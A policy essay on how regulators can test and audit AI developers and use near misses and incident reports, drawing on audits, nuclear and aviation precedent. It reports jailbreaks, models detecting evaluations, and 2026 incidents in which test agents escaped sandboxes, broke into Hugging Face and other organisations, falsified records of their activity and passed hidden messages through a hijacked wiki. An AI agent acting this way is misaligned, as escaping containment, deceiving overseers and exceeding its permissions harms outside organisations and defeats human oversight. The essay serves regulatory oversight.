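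The AI Office also needs staff to read the replies. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems right for catastrophic harm. A request to 30 companies about training data may be justified on other grounds, but it occupies some of the same staff.

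### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An agency that cannot check every record itself can require firms to hire outside auditors. These auditors can bring expertise that the agency lacks, but they may also want the firms to hire them again.

The best evidence on this problem comes from another experiment in Gujarat, run at about the same time as the one on inspections. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to commission environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the auditor sent its readings to the regulator.

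The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. Half continued as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest people.

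The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate improvement relative to how much plants differ from one another. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. The emission limits and penalties had not changed, so the plants apparently cut their pollution because the regulator was now likely to learn their true emissions.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show exactly how much each contributed. A rough calculation suggests how they support one another. Suppose an AI auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years if its reports are favourable. An honest, unfavourable report could then cost it $10 million. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and catches every false report among them, the penalty for lying has to exceed $50 million to outweigh the lost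 fees. If an official also assigns the auditor each year and pays a fixed fee, a favourable report earns nothing extra, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

Two features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to reproduce. There are only five to ten frontier AI developers, so an auditor who offends one loses a large share of the market. The few people who know enough to do the audits may also have worked for a developer recently or hope to do so soon, and assigning auditors at random helps less if all of them have conflicts of interest.

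The engineers who repeated the readings could put a probe in the same chimney and get a number. A second AI auditor could similarly check whether the developer ran a test, whether the monitor was on, and whether the published score matched the files. It would have much more trouble disproving another auditor's opinion that the safeguards were "adequate". Audit duties for AI should therefore require auditors to report as many checkable facts as possible and keep their opinions separate.

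### Who picks and pays the AI auditor

In most schemes for auditing technology companies, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, as in Gujarat before the reform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit by an auditor they choose. It restricts other business between the platform and the auditor and forbids fees that depend on the result, but the platform can still hire a different auditor next time.

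Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It does not require outside testers, although Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as a duty under the Act, according to ECO. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to appoint independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and arranges their access. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta did not.

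California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. SB 53, which was enacted, does not require this, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm from its models. Each developer could have chosen which certifier to approach. If certifiers had competed for the same few developers, each would have had a reason to be slightly easier to satisfy than its rivals. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a lax certifier, but someone would first have had to notice that it was lax.

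AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency that collected reports of misconduct, and restricted them from taking jobs at companies they had audited. Companies would still have chosen and paid their own auditors. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 became law that year. A public register would help a regulator notice an auditor that never found anything wrong, which would have been useful in Gujarat.

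The Commission's own evaluations under Article 92 come closer to Gujarat's reformed system. The Commission appoints the independent experts, from an open call, a standing list or its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contract between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but it cannot choose the expert. The regulation does not require a second team to repeat the expert's work, which was an important part of the Gujarat design. The Commission could add this by occasionally giving two experts the same task and comparing their findings.

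Audits also differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit requires deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads an institute set up to promote these audits.

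Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend considerably on what the company gives them. At the highest, they verify claims continuously and in ways that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive them. The scale would stop a developer from using the same word for two weeks of limited access and a year of close examination. An enforcer could also use it to judge how much to trust a clean report, which at the lower levels might only mean that the company left out the relevant file. An enforcer would most want the highest level, but it needs methods that nobody has fully developed.

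Even a good audit requirement depends on officials checking whether companies comply. New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. The city department that enforces the law looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to their December 2025 report. The department had received very few complaints, which it could easily have taken as a sign that the law was working.

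### Staging the attack

The NRC stages mock attacks on American nuclear plants to find out, before a real attack, whether the plants can stop terrorists. In these "force-on-force" exercises, a trained team tries to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides carry weapons modified to fire lasers. Since 2005, federal law has required an exercise at each plant at least every three years.

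In the NRC's 1990s programme, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants. No real attack had revealed these weaknesses, and they were not obvious from the guards' training records or security plans.

The tests were also easier than a real attack. GAO reported in 2003 that plants knew about the exercises well in advance, and that some used more guards than they normally had on duty. Some exercises used rubber guns, which made it hard to tell who had hit whom. A plant that fails with extra guards and months of warning almost certainly has a problem, but a pass under those conditions is much weaker evidence that the plant is secure.

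A pass is weaker evidence of good security when plants have warning of the exercise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all plants have weak security, and well-defended plants pass 95% of exercises. If weak plants pass 60% of the time because they have warning, 39% of the plants that pass are weak. If a more realistic exercise lets weak plants pass only 20% of the time, that share falls to 17%. A regulator that makes its tests more realistic will probably see pass rates fall at first, and should expect questions about why security seems to be getting worse.

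The exercises also revealed problems with the regulator. The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998 and restored it only after public criticism. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at almost half the plants, so the attackers would often face guards from their own company. The NRC trained and evaluated the attackers, but GAO still noted the potential conflict of interest.

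The concern had a precedent. That January, the Department of Energy's inspector general had reported on a mock attack at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee that Wackenhut also guarded. Guards there had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios before the test, and the inspector general called the results tainted and unreliable. The inquiry began because the guards had performed unusually well. If an AI developer's test results suddenly become excellent, a regulator should likewise ask whether anyone there knew the questions in advance.

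### Testing the regulator without warning

GAO also runs covert tests, in which the people being tested don't know about the test. In 2007 its investigators tested whether a terrorist could buy radioactive material for a dirty bomb, a device that spreads contamination with ordinary explosives. They invented a company with no premises and applied to the NRC for a licence, which the NRC granted within 28 days without visiting. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and arranged to buy enough material to be dangerous, but did not take delivery.

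A second invented company applied to the state of Maryland, which handles its own licensing. GAO withdrew the application when officials there said they would inspect the site, because an ordinary visit would have stopped the scheme. The NRC tightened its procedures, but when GAO tried again in 2016 with three invented companies, one obtained a licence.

In other covert tests, in 2009, GAO investigators carried bomb components past the guards at all ten federal buildings they tested. The guards worked for contractors, but the Federal Protective Service was responsible for making sure they had the right training. In tests that GAO reported in 2024, contract guards failed to notice a prohibited item, such as a baton or pepper spray, in about half of 27 attempts. Both samples are small, but a regulator that had been relying on contractors' training certificates would learn more from a few such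 tests than from collecting many more certificates.

An AI regulator could test itself in the same way. An inspector general could send a fake but realistic tip about a missing safeguard through the whistleblower channel and record how long officials take to respond. The inspector general could also plant an error in a developer's submission, with the developer's help, to see whether the official reviewing it catches the error. These tests are cheap, and they produce a failure rate by which to judge the agency's work when there have been no catastrophes.

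Inspectors could also run covert tests at developers. With the agreement of one or two senior managers, they could have an agent attempt a forbidden connection during an ordinary working week and see whether anyone responds. This tests the staff as well as the monitoring software, which is of little use if nobody reads its alarms for days.

### Government tests of AI models

Governments have been testing models for several years, mostly by agreement with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both examine models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards.

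Some results are specific enough to be useful evidence. In 2025 the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that the testers found two new security flaws which, combined with a method of hijacking the agent, could let an attacker take control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had run its own tests, which suggests that it needed the outside help.

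The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its testers found a "universal jailbreak" for every system they examined. This is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. Since every system would fail a pass-or-fail test, the time the testers needed is more informative. For biological misuse, they took about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. A regulator could require models to withstand a minimum number of hours of expert attack, although a person who spends a week finding a jailbreak can then quickly share it with thousands of others.

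When such tests are used as evidence in an enforcement case, it is easier to show that a safeguard fails than that it works, because investigators can repeat a successful attack in front of a judge. A pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the success rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as 1%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the testers would have had a 22% chance of seeing no successes, but someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one. A determined attacker will also look for kinds of attack that the testers forgot to try.

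Tests for dangerous abilities can miss abilities that a model has. If a model fails to design a pathogen, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A developer has a commercial reason to stop trying once the model fails. An enforcer should therefore ask how hard the testers tried, and whether a second team got the same model to do more.

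### When the model can tell that it is a test

Regulators have encountered products that complied with the rules only while being tested. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Laboratory tests had missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

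Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, though later models may well do better.

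There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, though recognition does not prove that it will. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety evaluation, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model produced text saying that it might be under test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model's behaviour became somewhat worse in certain tests, so its good results had depended partly on those signals.

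Enforcers can respond by testing a released model through ordinary customer accounts, much as the researchers drove the Volkswagens. They can also build tests from records of real use, which makes the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or repeat Anthropic's experiment. The EU's July regulation appears to give them the access they would need for that experiment, because it allows investigators to inspect and modify a system's state during an evaluation. Few people know how to run this experiment well, and suppressing a signal inside a model can change other things about its behaviour, so a court might reasonably want another method to confirm the result.

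More realistic tests are also more dangerous. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents broke out of tests and attacked real organisations. Connecting an agent to the internet makes a test more convincing but gives the agent a way to hurt someone, while sealing it off completely may make it obvious that the test isn't real. Nuclear guards in a drill know that the lasers are harmless and are supposed to behave as if they were not, but nobody can rely on a model to do the same.

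Governments will have to manage this themselves. The Commission is building its own secure environments for examining the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Before running a dangerous test in one, it should attempt a few forbidden connections to check that its monitor stops them.

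## Using near misses and smaller incidents as evidence

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought their approach clearance meant they could descend immediately. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

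The United flight was a near miss, an event in which some safeguards failed but the serious harm they guard against did not follow. It hurt nobody, and it revealed the cause of the next crash. An AI regulator could also learn about catastrophic harm from near misses, without staging anything, but it has to hear about them and work out which ones matter.

### What a near miss adds to a clean record

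Suppose a developer runs 100 risky tests of autonomous agents in a year, with three safeguards on each test. A catastrophe happens only if all three fail at once. If the safeguards fail independently of one another, a year might look like this:

| Chance that each safeguard fails in a test | Chance of a year without a catastrophe | Average number of tests in which exactly two safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
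| 5% | 99% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 45% | 9.6 |

A regulator learns very little from a year without a catastrophe, because even the worst of these developers has such a year almost half the time. It learns much more from near misses. A developer with ten of them almost certainly has safeguards that fail more than 5% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on the three safeguards failing independently. If one flaw can disable all of them, a catastrophe is more likely than the table shows and may happen without any near misses first. In its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI similarly concluded that companies need overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

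### Slips, falls and explosions

A small failure is evidence about a large one only if the two share causes. BP misjudged this at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP appointed a panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker.

The Baker Panel's report, published in January 2007, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions caused by losing control of dangerous materials. The panel found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety at its American refineries. Those rates had been improving, which gave managers false confidence.

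Handrails and better boots can prevent falls at a refinery, but they do not fix a broken level gauge on a tank. A declining injury rate was therefore a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, and earlier incidents were a better one. The Chemical Safety Board found that the unit that exploded had released flammable material through the same vent stack in eight serious incidents over the previous decade, and that its main tower had often overfilled during start-up. These events involved the same equipment and kind of failure as the explosion, but managers had not properly investigated them.

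AI developers could make BP's mistake by counting whatever is easiest to count. A company might halve the number of offensive replies its chatbot gives, which is worth doing, but learn nothing about whether its monitoring would stop an agent that broke out of a test. A regulator should ask which safeguard failed and whether the company relies on the same safeguard to prevent a catastrophe. When an agent escapes from a sealed test environment, the safeguards that failed are also meant to prevent catastrophes involving loss of control. The escape is much weaker evidence about whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, because different safeguards are supposed to prevent that.

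### Mistaking luck for safety

Even people who hear about a near miss may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) and related work. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

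In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through a likely storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on. Everyone had the same information about the odds of wrecking the rover, so the earlier luck should not have made the drive seem safer. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses can make a risk feel more acceptable even when people know the odds have not changed.

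Relaxing after surviving a danger is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous storms are, coming through ten of them is some evidence that storms are survivable. But the rover's drivers already knew the odds, so surviving told them nothing new about the risk. The exercises were also hypothetical, so the size of the effect inside an AI company is unknown.

The way a near miss is described seems to affect how people respond to it. In a later set of studies, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions when a near miss seemed to show resilience, and more when the description emphasised how close the disaster had come. A regulator could therefore use its reporting form to ask what would have happened if the last working safeguard had failed too. If it asks only what harm occurred, developers can answer "none", and whoever reads the report may set it aside.

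### Why a company might keep quiet

Developers see most of their near misses before anyone else does, and a firm that expects punishment for what it reports will report less. To encourage reporting, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that violators who report themselves should pay slightly less than the penalty they could expect, on average, if they kept quiet.

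Suppose ten companies each commit a violation that carries a $100 million fine, and the regulator catches one in ten. Each company expects to lose $10 million. Without self-reporting, the regulator discovers one violation and collects $100 million. If it offers a fine of $9.9 million to anyone who reports, all ten companies do better by reporting. The regulator then collects $99 million and learns about all ten violations. Deterrence hardly changes, because a violation still costs a company about $10 million. The regulator also no longer has to investigate the ten companies to find out what they did.

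For an AI developer, though, the fine may be the smallest cost of reporting, because a report could also delay a product or lead to lawsuits. Suppose the delay and lawsuits would cost the company $30 million, which it would avoid if nobody ever found out. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing $130 million (the $100 million fine plus the same $30 million), an average loss of $13 million. It would therefore lose less on average by keeping quiet, even if there were no fine for violations it reported. To change that, the regulator would have to raise the fine for hidden violations above $270 million or catch more than about 23% of them.

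SB 53 gives developers only a weak incentive to report incidents because its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that expected reporting to be expensive would gain by keeping quiet unless it was almost certain to be caught. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which gives it far more room to set lower fines for developers that report incidents than for those that hide them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also discourage reporting, because it cited an incident count that the company itself had supplied.

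Kaplow and Shavell also assume that the violator knows it has broken a rule. A company that never looks for escaped agents has nothing to report, however much reporting would reduce its penalty.

### What aviation protects

After the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems, but many were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details from each report before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, but crimes and accidents don't qualify.

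A separate FAA programme is a closer model for AI developers because it covers companies. An airline that discloses an accidental violation before the agency learns of it, and fixes the problem to the agency's satisfaction, usually avoids a fine. Without the condition about timing, a company could wait until an inspector or journalist was about to expose a failure and then claim credit for reporting it.

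International aviation rules also call for investigations that do not assign blame. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) cite these rules, along with industrial safety and banking, as precedents for learning from near misses. They add that no binding AI framework requires developers to report near misses.

If reports are protected, officials may learn of conduct that deserves punishment and be unable to punish it. A developer could even report many failures and fix none of them. An AI regulator could limit this problem by protecting the report of an event while still penalising a company that fails to add missing safeguards. The regulator would also need to keep its promises, since one well-publicised fine based on a protected report could stop companies from reporting.

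A regulator can check whether developers are finding and reporting their incidents by looking at the mix of minor and serious ones in their reports. Minor failures normally outnumber serious ones, so a developer that reports one major break-in and no smaller failures is probably missing the smaller ones or choosing not to report them.

### What SB 53 and the EU require

Legal duties to report AI incidents are new. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California later adopted them in SB 53.

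Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the voluntary Code of Practice calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates and a final report (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance.

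| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
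| First report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Later reports | Optional | Under the Code, updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

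California requires very little detail about an incident. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can use the same channel, which could help when a victim or an outside researcher notices a problem first. The Code's signatories have to explain the chain of events, the root cause and what they have done about it. These explanations would be much more useful to an enforcer because they show whether the incident shares causes with something worse.

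### Triggers that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response, then applied them to ten documented incidents to find the criteria's weaknesses. From the results, they identified four features of current rules that cause incidents to go undetected.

Most reporting triggers require someone to confirm that harm has occurred, which is their most important flaw when the harm could be catastrophic. Under SB 53's trigger for stolen model weights, a developer would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model's weights until the theft led to death or injury. The developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thief did with the weights, and the victims may have no idea that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the World Health Organization's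 rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

The rules also assess each incident separately. Three minor escapes in a month may not matter individually, but if all three exploited the same weakness, a fourth could be serious. European financial regulation already requires firms to assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

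Some triggers are also too vague for a developer to apply. The deception trigger in SB 53 is the only one of the four that does not depend on harm, but the developer has to decide whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". It may be unsure, and it has an incentive to resolve the doubt in its own favour. Finally, rules built around single events miss continuous harms, such as chatbots that gradually worsen users' mental health. This gap matters a great deal for public health but less for sudden catastrophes.

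The study's sample of ten incidents is small, and other assessors might have classified them differently. The proposed criteria excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. So even a rule that covers near misses depends on someone knowing what the model did.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a reporting case

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

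| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unofficial message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led to an investigation. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
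| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI revealed suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role |

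OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems. But Hugging Face found the break-in several days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. By then, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to the letter from the Iowa Attorney General and 14 other state attorneys general. The letter relies on public reporting, which suggests that these 15 states had no private warning.

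Accounts differ on when the EU learned of the break-in. The European Commission has said that OpenAI told it before going public. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about it from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI told the AI Office privately and Benifei, who does not work there, found out when the public did, which seems the most likely explanation.

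The early notice was also of little use. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission can have had little more than a day's notice before publication. By then the break-in had been over for a week. So even if Benifei was wrong about the blog post, his larger point that the EU depended on the company to tell it still holds.

#### Which rule applied

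The clearest legal trigger for reporting was the EU's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the incident probably did not meet the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. But the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. OpenAI had also signed the Code, which contains a similar rule with a five-day deadline. If that period began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report.

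Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. OpenAI could also have objected that the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, since it said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never intended to release. LawAI answers that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The incident therefore fell more clearly within the Act partly because of the timing of that release. If only unreleased models had carried out the break-in, it might have gone unreported.

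SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, which did not kill or injure anyone and fell far short of a catastrophe. The deception trigger might apply because some agents falsified records of their own activity, but OpenAI would have had to conclude that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI adds that public data do not show whether the internal model used enough computing power for SB 53 to cover it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

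#### The warnings before the break-in

The events of May, June and early July were near misses. The agents evaded their containment but hurt nobody outside the company, and the same weaknesses contributed to the break-in that followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI did shut down and repair the compromised system on 5 July, but it restarted the tests two days later, and the agents found another way out within about a day.

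The decision about the 27 June alert fits the pattern of complacency that Dillon and Tinsley describe, since agents had already misbehaved for weeks without harming anyone. It does not prove that the people who handled the alert were complacent, and they may have had good reasons at the time. The company acknowledges in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

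OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell a regulator about any of these events before the break-in. A rule covering near misses might have given the AI Office a report of the 5 July compromise, with its root cause, before the agents reached Hugging Face. With a five-day deadline, the report would have been due on 10 July. The Office might not have read it in time or known what to do with it, but it would have had grounds to ask why the tests had resumed.

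The early warnings also fell outside the main independent review. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers could therefore explain how the agents worked together during the attack, but not why the company had missed its chances to prevent it. A regulator that relies on an outside review should set the review period itself and start it at the first sign of the failure.

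### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in turned out to be one of many incidents. LawAI describes an earlier one in May, when OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office. In June, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it reported the breach.

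OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Its leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. The company later filed a report with the Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so it is unclear which, if any, of the Code's deadlines applied.

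Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. By November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

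These disclosures show that containment failed in related ways at both OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months, though they are no basis for ranking the two companies. A regulator could reasonably treat the failures as evidence about the whole industry, including developers that have disclosed nothing, and ask each developer how it would know if one of its agents had escaped.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

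In September, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend ways of extending incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations published in November call for wider reporting, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, but they are not yet law.

Under LawAI's more detailed proposals, developers would have to report certain events whether or not harm follows. These include theft of unreleased model weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. A developer can tell whether an agent has escaped much more easily than it can tell whether the escape "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe. For near misses not on the list, LawAI would require a report if the developer itself thought the event mattered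 to public safety, public health or national security. This requirement would be hard to enforce because an official would have to prove what the company thought, though internal messages might show it.

To keep wider reporting from overwhelming a small office with trivial reports, a regulator could ask for immediate reports only when an agent gets past a control, and a monthly count of the attempts that failed. Agents probably try forbidden things many times a day in a large developer's tests, and nobody needs a separate report each time a working control stops one. The regulator would then need to investigate the serious incidents. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report, and proposes powers to obtain records and testimony and to examine the systems involved.

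LawAI also proposes letting California send confidential warnings to other developers exposed to the same weakness, which SB 53 does not allow. In 1974, United's pilots knew about the danger in the approach to Dulles, but TWA's pilots, who most needed the information, did not.

A duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents may be the most important proposal. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and the Code's from the day it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement a week after the break-in ended, and outsiders found the wiki before the company acknowledged it. Without a duty to look for incidents, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report, and one with no monitoring may never have to report.

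## Grading a failure by what it could have caused

When a failure has hurt nobody, officials have to judge how serious it was by estimating the harm it could have caused. Nuclear regulators probably have the most experience of this, because they have spent decades grading faults at plants where no accident followed.

### How the NRC colours a finding

Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded inspection findings by how much each one raised the chance of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. Core damage doesn't always hurt people outside the plant, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. But a reactor is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe without core damage, and engineers can model the failures that lead to it.

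The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines the four colours, and the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out what follows:

| Colour | Added probability of core damage in a year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 in 1,000,000 or less | The operator fixes the problem under ordinary inspection |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection reviews the operator's account of the cause |
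| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors also assess for themselves how far the problem extends |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A much broader inspection, an outside review of the plant's safety culture and a meeting with the NRC's commissioners. The NRC also considers orders, including a shutdown |

Several yellow findings at once bring the same response as a red one. If the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that an operator can protect the public, it orders the plant to shut down. Since May 2026, a white finding that the operator itself identified no longer triggers the extra inspection, which gives operators a reason to look for their own faults.

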